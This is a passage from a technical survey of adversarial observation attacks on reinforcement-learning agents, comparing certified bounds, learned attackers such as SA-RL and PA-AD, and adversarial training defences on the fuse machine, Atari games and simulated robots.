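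The original inequality can fail, however. Consider a fuse machine with γ = 0.5 and an error probability of 0.1, where each correct press gives a reward of 1, and the first wrong press and every step after it give −1. The nominal return is 2 and the worst-case return is 1.27. The loss of 0.73 exceeds the original bound of 0.6 but is within the corrected bound of 0.8.

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, as they do on the plain machine and the original fuse machine, action values differ by at most 1/(1 − γ). This halves the constant, and the bound becomes q/(1 − γ)².

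### How close the bound comes to the truth

An agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 can lose at most 1/(1 − γ) in total. The bound reaches this maximum at q = 1 − γ and is uninformative from there on. At γ = 0.99, the threshold is a 1% probability that the attacker can change the agent's action. Discounting at 0.99 gives future steps a total weight of 100, so a 1% error probability means about one induced error within the period that matters, and the bound must cover the case where a single error loses all later reward.

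The bound is linear in q, so it is too pessimistic for larger q. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) explains why for a closely related problem, predicting a policy's value from a slightly wrong model of the environment. The usual proof adds the same amount of misplaced probability at every step, and the total soon exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the state distributions under the true and wrong models still overlap.

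The same idea works for an observation attack. If the distance between the clean and the attacked action distributions is at most q, one can draw the two actions together so that they agree with probability at least 1 − q. As long as they agree, the attacked run and the clean run are identical. The chance that they have agreed at every step from 0 to t is at least (1 − q)ᵗ⁺¹. With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected loss at step t is then at most 1 − (1 − q)ᵗ⁺¹, and the discounted sum of these losses gives

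loss ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − q)/(1 − γ(1 − q))

Lobel and Parr prove that their version of this formula is the best possible. Their example has one state that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives 0. In the altered version, the process can move from the first state to the second and never return. With the right settings, this example is the same as the fuse machine.

| Largest distance q, at γ = 0.99 | Loss on the plain machine | Loss on the fuse machine, which equals the tight bound | Linear bound |
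|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 91.7 | 1,000 |

For small q, the linear bound is nearly exact on the fuse machine and about a hundred times too high on the plain one. No cleverer proof can close this gap using the network alone, because any bound that covers all environments has to cover the fuse machine. Given q = 0.01, a nominal return of 100 and rewards between 0 and 1, the worst-case return could be anything from 49.7 to 100. (It would be 100 on a machine where both buttons always pay.)

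Information about the environment quickly narrows the range. The derivation replaced the gap between the best and worst action values in a state with the largest gap that any environment allows. An evaluator who knows that the gap never exceeds g can bound the loss by qg/(1 − γ). On the plain machine, a wrong press loses 1, so g = 1 and the bound at q = 0.001 is 0.1, which equals the true loss. On the fuse machine, g = 100 and the bound is 10.

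Chen and colleagues run into the same difficulty when they try to choose a budget that keeps an agent's loss below a set tolerance. Their calculation needs d_ν, the states that the attacked agent visits, and they note that computing it accurately generally requires knowledge of the dynamics. Estimating it from attacked runs is possible but expensive to repeat for every candidate budget. They therefore substitute the states of unattacked runs and add a penalty, with weight α, for attacks that change the policy a lot. They also prove a limit on how far the loss can overshoot the tolerance:

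overshoot ≤ γ² (max|A_π|)²/(2α(1 − γ)³)

They set α = 0.15 for one agent, which was trained to make a simulated one-legged robot hop. If γ is 0.99 and no advantage exceeds 1, the limit is over three million, so any practical assurance must come from their experiments.

### Agents that don't choose at random

The total variation bound is least useful for deterministic policies. Zhang and colleagues point out that for an agent that always takes its highest-scoring action, the distance is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes. If the attacker can change the action in even one state, q is therefore 1 and the bound is uninformative.

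Andam and colleagues reduce this problem by replacing the largest distance over all states with an average over the states that the unattacked policy visits. This is valid because the performance difference lemma also holds with the two policies swapped, with the states coming from the clean run and the action values from the attacked one. Suppose the attacker has complete control in states that account for 0.05% of the discounted time in clean runs, and none elsewhere. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the loss is then at most 0.0005 × 10,000 = 5. Computing the average requires clean runs as well as the network. The average still can't distinguish the two machines, because their clean runs are identical.

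With continuous actions, matters are worse. Any change in a deterministic action, however tiny, counts as a distance of 1. Zhang and colleagues get around this by adding Gaussian noise to the action. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker can move the intended action by a small distance d, the total variation distance is about 0.4d/σ. (Their formula gives twice this because its proof omits the factor of one half in the usual definition.)

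Under the car's certificate, false readings change the steering by at most 15 centimetres. At γ = 0.9 the linear bound is informative only if q is below 0.1, and for a 15-centimetre change that requires steering noise with a standard deviation of at least 60 centimetres. On the road with a metre of clearance on each side, noise of this size has nearly a one in ten chance of sending the car into a wall on the first step, even without an attacker. The guarantee would also apply only to the noisy car. The ordinary car never touches a wall on that road under any allowed attack, but proving this requires knowing where the walls are and the rule s′ = s + a.

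### Certified values are not certified returns

Many agents also have a network that estimates action values, but certified bounds on its outputs are not necessarily bounds on return.

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use such bounds to defend an agent. Their method, CARRL, starts with a trained deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each discrete action. A DQN agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. CARRL assumes that the true state could be anywhere within the budget ε of the observation. It uses linear relaxation to find a guaranteed lower bound on the network's estimate for each action over all these states, then takes the action with the highest lower bound. If an obstacle might be slightly closer than it appears, the agent tends to choose an action that looks acceptable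 in either case.

CARRL also computes a certificate, δ, for each decision by subtracting the chosen action's lower bound from the highest upper bound of any action. The chosen action can be worse than the best action for the unknown true state by at most δ.

"Worse" here refers to the network's own estimates. Everett and colleagues use "Q-values" to mean a neural network's approximation, which they assume has converged to the optimal values through training. The proof concerns only how the network's outputs vary over the set of possible states, so it would hold equally for a network with random weights.

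Suppose a network gives a value of 100 to the button that the lamp indicates and 99 to the other. These values are correct for the plain machine. If a stronger attacker can make the lamp look either colour, each button's estimate ranges from 99 to 100, so CARRL certifies that either choice lowers the return by at most 1. CARRL would certify the same bound for this network on the fuse machine, where a wrong press lowers the return by 100. Clean logs from the fuse machine contain no wrong presses, so training on them may not correct the estimate of 99.

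The performance difference lemma can turn these certificates into a guarantee on return, given a bound on the error in the network's values. If the values were exactly optimal and every decision under attack had a certificate of at most δ, the agent's return would be at most δ/(1 − γ) below optimal. If the values could be off by up to e, this bound would grow to (δ + 2e)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of half a point on a scale of 100 makes the bound 100, the whole scale, even when δ is zero. Optimal values depend on the dynamics and rewards, so bounding e requires checking the network against the environment.

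Everett and colleagues regard the value function as a first step towards including the effects of actions on later states in certification, which seems fair. CARRL can also help in practice. In *Cartpole*, a standard test, an agent tries to balance a pole for up to 200 steps. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an earlier version of the work, random noise in the observations reduced a standard agent's average from 199 steps to 141, and CARRL raised it to 180. These results come from running the agent in its environment under random noise, which is usually much milder than the worst attack.

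### Certification rates and measured returns

Zhang and colleagues report both the return of agents that play Atari games and their action certification rate, which is the share of actions during play that provably stay the same under any allowed attack. They compare a standard DQN with agents they call SA-DQN, whose training includes a penalty when an altered image could change the agent's preferred action. One version of SA-DQN estimates the penalty by searching for harmful images, and the other computes it from certified bounds.

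The attack in the comparison, projected gradient descent, adjusts the image in ten small steps to change the agent's action. The scores are averages over 50 games:

| Game | Agent | Score without attack | Score under attack | Certified actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Standard DQN | 21 | −21 | 0% |
| Pong | SA-DQN, search | 21 | 21 | 0% |
| Pong | SA-DQN, bounds | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | Standard DQN | 34.0 | 0 | 0% |
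| Freeway | SA-DQN, search | 33.9 | 23.7 | 0% |
| Freeway | SA-DQN, bounds | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | Standard DQN | 1,308 | 56 | 0% |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN, search | 1,245 | 1,006 | 0% |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN, bounds | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN, search | 34,032 | 20,402 | 0% |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN, bounds | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

Two Pong agents both have a certification rate of zero, but under attack one drops from the best possible score to the worst, while the other's score does not fall at all. A rate of zero means only that the verifier proved nothing, which often happens with networks that were not trained for tight bounds.

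The RoadRunner agent trained with bounds kept its full score under attack, although the verifier could not certify more than half of its actions. A stronger, 50-step attack didn't lower the score either. Perhaps the uncertified actions were safe and the bounds were too loose to prove it, or perhaps the attack changed some actions that hardly mattered. A better attack may also exist, since this one doesn't plan ahead.

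Unlike lower rates, a rate of 100% also guarantees the score under attack. Zhang and colleagues claim this guarantee for Pong. The guarantee doesn't mean the agent plays well, though. The fully certified Freeway agent scores 30, about four points less than the others score without an attack.

The guarantee no longer holds once the certification rate falls even slightly below 100%. In BankHeist, 1.6% of steps are uncertified. Suppose the attacker fully controls the agent at a random 1.6% of steps and has no control at the rest. The worst-case return would then be 98.4 on the plain machine, but 0.984/(1 − 0.99 × 0.984), or about 38, on the fuse machine. BankHeist may well be closer to the plain machine, but we can't tell that from the certification rate.

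Results also vary for simulated robots, which have continuous actions. Zhang and colleagues trained agents with a similar penalty based on bounds. In all five environments they tested, the certified limits on how much these agents' actions could change were a few times smaller than those for ordinary agents. Under the strongest of their attacks, the pendulum-balancing agent kept its full score of 1,000, but the four-legged Ant fell from 2,254 to 1,820 and the one-legged Hopper from 3,128 to 1,202. The attack budgets and networks also differed between these tasks, so the environments can't account for all of the variation.

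Chen and colleagues shifted the readings of a single Hopper agent, one at a time, by a constant 0.4. The agent scored 3,548 with no shift, 3,584 when they shifted the torso's angle, and 415 when they shifted its rate of rotation. The experiment doesn't show whether the angle shift barely changed the agent's actions or changed them harmlessly, but either way the size of the budget predicted the loss poorly.

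Zhang and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the dynamics and rewards makes a "certified reward" impossible for most tasks. This is too strong as a general statement, because later work obtains lower bounds on return from sampled runs or a model. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) proposes a faster measure for agents with discrete actions, Greedy Worst-Case Reward, which takes time proportional to the length of the run because it does not follow every possible branch. It still needs an environment to supply the rewards, and a greedy choice at each step can miss the worst case, as it did at the two forks.

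## How do learned attackers estimate the worst-case return, and how far can the estimate be trusted?

An evaluator who can run the agent in its environment can look for harmful attacks by trial and error. The agent's return under any attack is an upper bound on its worst-case return, but it is much harder to tell how far below this bound the true value lies.

Most evaluations include some attacks that don't plan ahead. At each step, these attacks search B(s) by following the gradients of a neural network. A critic-based attack uses the agent's own value estimates. Maximal action difference (MAD) changes the agent's action as much as possible. Robust Sarsa runs the agent to train a new network that estimates the value of each action, with extra training to keep the estimates stable under small changes. It then shows the agent an observation that leads to an action with a low estimate. These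 estimates are for a future without attacks, so Robust Sarsa can fail in the same way as the value-based attacker at the two forks.

### Training an attacker

The attacker's problem is an MDP, so an algorithm that can train an agent can also train an attacker. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trained a second neural network as the attacker, which later papers call SA-RL.

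At every step of a run, the attacker's network takes the true state s and outputs a change Δ to the observation. The result, s + Δ, may lie outside B(s), so the program projects it onto B(s), replacing it with the nearest allowed observation. For an ℓ∞ ball, this means clipping each coordinate to within ε of its true value. The agent acts on the projected observation, and the environment returns a reward r and a next state s′. The program stores s, Δ, −r and s′ as one step of the attacker's experience. After each batch of steps, a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the attacker's network so that changes that led to high totals of −r become more likely.

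On the narrow bridge, for example, an untrained attacker might propose Δ = −0.8 when the car is in the centre. Clipping changes this to −0.3, the car moves 15 centimetres to the right, and the attacker's reward is −1. If the attacker pushes the same way again, the car hits the railing and all later rewards are 0, whereas pushing the other way keeps the car on the bridge and the attacker keeps getting −1. After enough runs, PPO makes repeated pushes in one direction more likely.

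The attacker treats the agent as part of its own environment, so it does not need access to the agent's weights or gradients. It does need the real environment or a simulator to supply the rewards and next states.

Zhang and colleagues tested SA-RL on four simulated robots that earn reward mainly by moving forward. Some of the agents had ordinary PPO training. Others, called SA-PPO, had the penalty on changes in action from the 2020 paper that introduced the SA-MDP. For each agent, the researchers trained 100 to 200 attackers with different settings and reported the one that left the lowest return. They did the same with 30 value networks for Robust Sarsa. The returns below are undiscounted averages over 50 runs:

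| Robot and agent | No attack | Critic-based | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 5,687 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 7,117 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3,167 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,472 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant, SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,805 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah, SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,589 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 |
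| Hopper, SA-PPO | 3,705 | 3,789 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO | 4,487 | 4,875 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 |

Robust Sarsa made the ordinary Ant and HalfCheetah agents stop moving. SA-RL made them run backwards, which is why their returns are negative. The SA-PPO agents usually lost much less, but SA-RL still reduced their returns more than any other attack in the table. Three of the four SA-PPO agents had a higher average return under the critic-based attack than under no attack. An evaluator who tried only that attack would have concluded that these agents were robust.

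A small grid-world experiment shows that neural network errors aren't the only cause of such failures. The agent stored its policy in a table, and the attacker could report only a cell next to the agent's true one. Without an attack, the agent easily reached its goal, but the trained attacker repeatedly led it into a trap.

### Choosing the action instead of the observation

The SA-RL attacker has to choose a value for every coordinate of the observation, which means 111 numbers per step for Ant. Atari observations are typically images of 84 by 84 pixels, so attacking an Atari agent takes at least 7,056 numbers per step. The attacker's aim is to cause harmful actions, which usually take far fewer numbers to specify.

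Sun and colleagues use this difference in an attacker called PA-AD, which consists of a director and an actor. If the agent is deterministic and has discrete actions, the director observes the true state and chooses a target action. The actor then searches B(s) for the observation at which the agent's score for the target exceeds its score for every other action by the widest margin. Only the director learns by reinforcement learning, while the actor runs a new search at each step using the policy network's gradients.

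If the agent chooses its actions at random, the director picks a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor pushes them as far that way as B(s) allows. The outer-boundary result from the previous section guarantees that this is enough. At the first fork, the director only has to learn whether to push the agent left or right. For continuous actions, the director picks a target action, and the actor brings the agent's action as close to it as possible. Ant has 8 motor commands, so the director chooses 8 numbers instead of the 111 in an observation.

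Sun and colleagues prove that an optimal director produces a worst-case attack. The proof assumes that the actor solves its search problem exactly, but in practice the search is approximate. Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD also requires the policy network's weights.

The smaller search space helped most in Atari games. Sun and colleagues trained both attackers for the same number of steps against ordinary DQN agents. In Pong, SA-RL lowered the agent's score from 21 to 20, while PA-AD lowered it to −21, the worst possible score. In RoadRunner, SA-RL lowered the score from 46,278 to 43,615, and PA-AD lowered it to 0. The Pong attack could change each pixel by at most 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about a twentieth of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image. Such an image can't store so small a change, so this attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the agent's software.

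Against robots trained with ordinary PPO, PA-AD found stronger attacks than SA-RL on three of the four robots, with returns of −2,580 versus −872 for Ant, 160 versus 636 for Hopper, and 804 versus 1,086 for Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL's attack was stronger, with a return of −660 versus −356 for PA-AD. With perfect training and an exact actor, both methods would find the worst-case return, so SA-RL must have missed the worst attack on the first three robots, and PA-AD must have missed it on HalfCheetah.

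### What an attack result proves

A stronger attacker can lower the upper bound on the worst-case return, but it can't show that no still stronger attack exists. Several agents looked robust until PA-AD arrived. The table includes ATLA-PPO agents, which trained together with a learned attacker:

| Robot and agent | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, SA-PPO | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
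| Ant, ATLA-PPO | 5,359 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| HalfCheetah, ATLA-PPO | 6,157 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Walker2d, ATLA-PPO | 3,842 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |

Before PA-AD, the SA-PPO Ant agent seemed to keep more than half of its return under the strongest known attack. PA-AD reduced the return to −1,296, so the earlier estimate of the worst-case return was at least 3,800 points too high, even though it came from more than a hundred trained attackers. PA-AD's figure is also only an upper bound on the true worst case.

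Planning doesn't guarantee a stronger attack in practice. In the full results of Zhang and colleagues, Robust Sarsa lowered the return of 5 of the 28 agents more than SA-RL did, including two in the table above.

A learned attacker can fail because it never tries the harmful sequence. For example, a robot might fall only after 30 consecutive misreports to the left and recover completely after any misreport to the right. Its reward stays the same until it falls, so partial progress earns the attacker nothing. An untrained attacker that picks left or right at random has about a one in a billion chance of completing the sequence in any given 30 steps. A few million steps of training would probably miss the attack, and the robot would appear safe. An evaluator with a model of the robot could find the attack by working backwards from the fall.

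The bound also applies to the expected return, which evaluators can only estimate from a limited number of runs. The lowest of many such estimates tends to be too low. Under SA-RL, the SA-PPO Hopper agent had an average return of 1,076 with a standard deviation of 791. If 200 equally strong attackers produced returns this variable and each was tested on 50 runs, the lowest average would typically be about 300 points below the true expected return. Retesting the chosen attacker on new runs removes this bias. It is too small to explain the fall of several thousand points on Ant, but it matters when two attacks give similar results.

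### Worst-case values from ordinary transitions

Another approach estimates the worst-case return without training an attacker. Liang, Sun and colleagues use it in WocaR-RL, a training method from *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022). The approach combines the policy network with ordinary transitions, which are records of a state s, an action a, the reward r and the next state s′.

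The method trains a network to estimate the worst-case action value Q̃(s, a) from the previous section. For each recorded transition, the network's estimate moves towards the target

y = r + γ min over a′ in Â(s′) of Q̃(s′, a′)

The set Â(s′) comes from certified bounds on the policy network's outputs. It contains every inducible action at s′, and possibly some that no allowed observation can cause. The estimate doesn't require carrying out an attack, because the transition shows the effect of action a in the true state, and the minimum accounts for attacks at later steps.

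The extra actions in Â(s′) can only lower the minimum, so a network that learned the exact solution for every state and action would give a lower bound on the worst-case return. An imperfect attacker instead overestimates the worst-case return, which makes the agent look too robust, as Liang and colleagues point out.

A real network has to learn these values from limited data, however, and the lowest value may belong to an action that rarely appears in the data. Suppose an attacker can make the lamp on the fuse machine look either colour, so both buttons are inducible, but the log contains only correct presses. Let x be the network's value for a wrong press, which no recorded transition corrects. The target for a correct press is then 1 + 0.99x. For any x below 100, this target is greater than x, so the estimated worst-case return is x. That estimate might be 99 or −50, depending on how the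 network generalises. The true worst-case return is 0, because the attacker can blow the fuse on the first step.

This problem is probably milder during WocaR-RL's own training. The agent chooses partly at random while it learns, so it tries many actions close to its preferred one. WocaR-RL also penalises large changes in action, which keeps the actions an attacker can induce close to the preferred one. An evaluator has much less reason to trust the estimate when working with only a fixed log and an agent whose actions an attacker can change drastically.

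Liang and colleagues compared the estimates with measured returns under PA-AD as agents trained on Walker2d and Ant. The two rose and fell together, but the estimates were single-digit numbers while the returns ran into the thousands, because the training procedure had rescaled the rewards. The shared trend suggests that the estimate is a useful training signal, but it doesn't show that the estimate is below the true worst-case return.

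### Thousands of attackers

Andam and colleagues tested agents from eight training methods on three simulated robots in 2026. For each combination of method and robot, they trained 2,328 attackers: 1,296 with PA-AD, 600 with SA-RL and 432 with Robust Sarsa. These covered 776 combinations of settings, each with three random seeds. They ran every attack 1,000 times. The table gives the strongest result from each type of attack for five of the 24 agents:

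| Robot and training method | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL alone | 5,666 | 401 | −89 | 51 |
| HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL with SA penalty | 4,786 | 4,397 | 4,469 | 4,458 |
| Hopper, WocaR-RL alone | 3,317 | 596 | 761 | 727 |
| Walker2d, SA penalty alone | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| Walker2d, RaC-Mono | 4,434 | 2,667 | 3,108 | 1,603 |

The SA penalty is the one used in SA-PPO. Liang and colleagues' original WocaR-RL already included a similar penalty, so the collapse of WocaR-RL without the SA penalty doesn't contradict their results. RaC-Mono, one of Andam and colleagues' own methods, is meant to prevent the worst-case return from falling as the agent learns.

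Robust Sarsa was the strongest of the three attacks on 13 of the 24 agents, SA-RL on 8 and PA-AD on 3. Robust Sarsa also took the least compute, 172 of the 1,382 processor-hours that each agent required. It won by only a few points on some agents, but on the Hopper agent in the table it beat PA-AD by 131 points. SA-RL and PA-AD could in principle have found any attack that Robust Sarsa found, so a clear win for Robust Sarsa means that their training missed a stronger attack.

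An estimate is somewhat more trustworthy when different attacks give similar results. For the second agent in the table, the three results lie within 73 points of each other, although all three attacks could still have missed the same weakness. The results for RaC-Mono differed widely, and without PA-AD the upper bound on its worst-case return would have been 2,667 instead of 1,603.

Two choices in the evaluation may make the agents look more robust than they are. Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs. If an attack makes a robot crash in one run out of five and has no effect on the rest, this average hardly changes. The reported figure can therefore be higher than the expected return under the attack, and it isn't strictly an upper bound on the worst-case return. Andam and colleagues also trained several agents with each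 method and reported the one that did best under attack, which favours agents whose weaknesses the attackers happened to miss.

The same training method can also produce agents with very different robustness. The return of the Walker2d agent with the SA penalty fell from 6,129 to 401 here, while that of the SA-PPO agent in the 2021 experiments fell only from 4,487 to 2,908 under SA-RL. An attack result for one agent is therefore only weak evidence about the method that produced it.

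This kind of evaluation is practical only in a simulator. Going by the published training lengths, training the attackers for a single agent took about four billion environment steps, which would take a physical robot more than six years at 20 steps per second. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists several observation attacks that can be designed without interacting with the environment, but measuring the harm any attack does still requires the environment or a model of it.

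### How the perturbation set changes the answer

Every result so far depends on the choice of B(s). Enlarging the set gives the attacker more options, so the worst-case return can only fall or stay the same. How quickly it falls varies greatly between agents.

Chen and colleagues measured this with four attacks: random noise, a critic-based attack, MAD and PA-AD. For each training method, they averaged the results of four agents. The table gives the largest loss that any of the four attacks caused on HalfCheetah, in discounted return with γ = 0.99:

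| Agent | Return without attack | Loss at ε = 0.05 | Loss at ε = 0.10 | Loss at ε = 0.15 | Loss at ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 421.5 | 84.8 | 253.5 | 321.2 | 399.2 |
| ATLA-PPO | 345.7 | 32.6 | 102.0 | 171.9 | 259.1 |
| WocaR-PPO | 331.4 | 6.6 | 8.8 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| SA-PPO | 349.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 9.7 | 11.6 |

The ATLA-PPO agents lost less than a tenth of their return at ε = 0.05 but three quarters of it at ε = 0.20. Reporting that an agent keeps 90% of its return under attack therefore means little without the attack budget ε.

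In Atari's Freeway, the fully certified SA-DQN agent from the 2020 experiments was guaranteed to keep its score of 30 at a budget of 1/255. Liang and colleagues used a budget of 3/255 to attack SA-DQN agents that had the same clean score. Projected gradient descent left the score at 30, but PA-AD reduced it to 9.5. An evaluator who used only projected gradient descent might have assumed that the guarantee also held at 3/255.

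Chen and colleagues also tested their custom budgets, which vary with the state and coordinate and are meant to keep the loss of discounted return below a set tolerance. They tried 48 combinations of robot, training method and tolerance. The largest loss they found was within the tolerance in 37 combinations (77%) and exceeded it by no more than a quarter in another four. SA-PPO agents on Walker2d lost 128 in discounted return with a tolerance of 40. Since they used only four kinds of attack, a stronger attacker could lower the success rate.

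These custom budgets can reverse the apparent ranking of agents. On Hopper with a uniform ε of 0.15, ordinary PPO agents lost 168.9 and SA-PPO agents lost 0.6. With custom budgets for a tolerance of 40, PPO lost 21.0 and SA-PPO lost 30.8. The method had given the SA-PPO agents larger budgets for nearly every coordinate, so their larger loss doesn't mean that PPO is more robust. The size of an agent's budgets measures how much error it can withstand, and its loss is only a check on whether those budgets match the tolerance.

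The measured damage also depends on whether the return is discounted. Within these custom budgets, PA-AD reduced the SA-PPO agents' total undiscounted reward on Hopper from 3,203 to 1,198, but their discounted return fell by no more than 30.8. At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps into the run is discounted to less than 1% of its original value. If the robot falls at that point, it loses half of a 1,000-step run but almost none of its discounted return.

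All of these sets limit how much each coordinate can change, which rules out some realistic changes to images. For example, removing a pedestrian from a camera image may leave what looks like an ordinary street, but it changes many pixels by more than a small budget allows. Faint noise added to every pixel stays within that budget and leaves the pedestrian clearly visible.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, tested realistic changes of this kind against agents with defences designed for small perturbations. In Pong, both SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN fell to about −21, the worst possible score, even when the attacker altered only a quarter of the images. In Freeway, an agent that cleans up its images before acting scored about 29 under conventional attacks with a budget of 15/255, but only 10.6 under one version of the realistic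 attack.

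## What happens when the agent is trained against the attacker?

A designer, unlike an evaluator, can change the policy. One who expects attacks wants the policy with the highest worst-case return, which means solving

max over π of min over ν of V_{π∘ν}(s₀)

where V_{π∘ν}(s₀) is the expected return from the starting state s₀ when the agent follows π under the attack ν. The agent commits to a policy, and the attacker studies it and responds with the most harmful attack. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. Preparing for one known attack isn't enough. McMahan and colleagues point out that an attacker could even lie about its method to lure the designer into a policy that suits a different attack.

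The attacker sees the true state, but the agent sees only the altered one. In most two-player games studied in reinforcement learning, both players see the true state, so an algorithm can work out the best moves one state at a time. Sun and Zheng (2024) explain in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* that this fails here because the same observation can come from many true states, so the agent has to choose one response for all of them.

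### No memoryless policy need be best everywhere

In an ordinary finite MDP, some deterministic, memoryless policy is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that this can fail under observation attacks. In the three-state example, the coin flip guarantees 50 from every state, while each deterministic policy guarantees less than 50 from at least one state.

Even among random policies, no single policy is best from every state. Always staying guarantees 100 from S₂ and S₃, the most any policy could earn. To match that, a policy must stay with certainty whatever the attacker shows it in those states, and the attacker can show it S₁. The policy therefore also stays when it really is in S₁, where it earns 0 instead of the 50 the coin flip would have earned.

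Policies in between guarantee a higher return from some starting states and a lower return from others. An agent that ignores its observations and stays with probability 0.9 guarantees returns of 60.7, 65.9 and 63.4 from S₁, S₂ and S₃. Staying with probability 0.99 changes these to 42.8, 85.1 and 71.1. A designer who knows how often each starting state occurs can maximise the average guaranteed return. In a finite environment, some memoryless policy achieves the highest average possible without memory, but an agent with memory might do better.

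### Why memory helps

When the agent adapts to an attacker whose strategy is fixed, each true state produces each observation with a fixed probability, so the agent faces a partially observable MDP, the model that the first section described for imperfect sensors. Zhang and colleagues proved this in 2021. The best policy for such a problem generally depends on earlier observations and actions, because they contain information about the current true state.

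The agent was trained against the attacker in the grid world where a trained attacker had repeatedly led it into a trap by reporting its position as a neighboring cell. Reaching the target gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and each visit to a trap gives −1. The paper lists the return under attack as −∞, which makes sense only as an undiscounted sum over an endless run. With the paper's discount factor γ of 0.9, even visiting a trap at every step would give a return of only −10.

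The researchers then kept this attacker fixed and ran SARSOP, a program that solves small partially observable problems. It produced a controller with eight nodes. The current node summarizes the run so far and determines the action, and the next observation determines which node follows. The controller earned close to the full reward despite the attack. But the attacker had learned to exploit the original policy, and a new attacker trained against the controller might do more damage.

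### How hard is the best defence?

McMahan and colleagues proved that even a nearly optimal defence against observation attacks is NP-hard to compute. Restricting both players to memoryless strategies doesn't help, because defending against even a single fixed attack means solving a partially observable problem. Finding the worst attack on a fixed policy, by contrast, takes polynomial time.

The difficulty comes from observation attacks. If the attacker can alter only actions, rewards or the true state, and the agent sees the resulting state, the designer can compute an optimal defence in polynomial time for runs of limited length. The computation starts at the last step and works backwards. In each state, it finds the attacker's best reply to every possible action, then picks the action with the highest return after that reply.

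Some defences are easy to find anyway. In the lava grid from the second section, the attacker can act only in two unmonitored regions. A defender who knows where they are can send the agent along a path between them, which earns the full return of 3 under any attack. The agent never enters the regions, so its reactions to false readings there don't need to improve.

### Alternating training

For larger environments, Zhang and colleagues proposed alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). In each round, the agent first runs under attack, and PPO updates its network while the attacker's network stays fixed. The agent's network then stays fixed while the attacker trains as in SA-RL. In the experiments, each network received one update per round. Because neither half of the problem is solved completely, the process is not guaranteed to reach the best policy.

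Some of the agents had an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next. Some also had the SA penalty on changes in action. For each method and robot, the researchers trained 21 agents, attacked all of them in six ways, and reported the agent with median robustness. The table gives the lowest return that any of the attacks produced:

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
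|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| PPO with LSTM | 784 | 1,259 | −886 | −513 |
| PPO under critic-based attacks | 291 | 733 | 447 | −672 |
| SA-PPO | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| ATLA | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |
| ATLA with LSTM and SA penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |

Memory helped ATLA agents on all four robots, but it did little for agents trained without false readings and made them less robust on HalfCheetah. Training against a weak attacker helped little, and on Hopper and Walker2d it left agents less robust than ordinary PPO did.

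Zhang and colleagues distinguish two weaknesses. A network's output may change sharply when its input changes slightly, or the policy itself may be unsafe under false readings even if it is stored exactly in a table, as in the grid world. The SA penalty addresses the first weakness, and ATLA is meant to address the second. The Hopper results support this distinction, since the penalty did not match ATLA at any strength they tried. The strongest setting also reduced the return without an attack to 1,436.

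The agents in the last row of the table appeared as "ATLA-PPO" in the previous section, where PA-AD, a different kind of attacker from the one they had trained against, reduced their returns much further. Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found that even random noise can greatly reduce the returns of agents trained against PA-AD. Noise reduced the Hopper agent's return from 3,449 to 1,564 and the HalfCheetah agent's from 6,289 to 3,414. The noise budget of 0.15 was twice what Zhang and colleagues had used for Hopper, but the same as theirs for HalfCheetah.

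### Tracking the possible true states

An agent can also use its history explicitly. Sun and Zheng have it keep a set M of all the true states that are consistent with what it has seen and done, which they call its belief. The agent then takes the action whose value is highest in the worst of these states:

action = argmax over a of min over s in M of Q(s, a)

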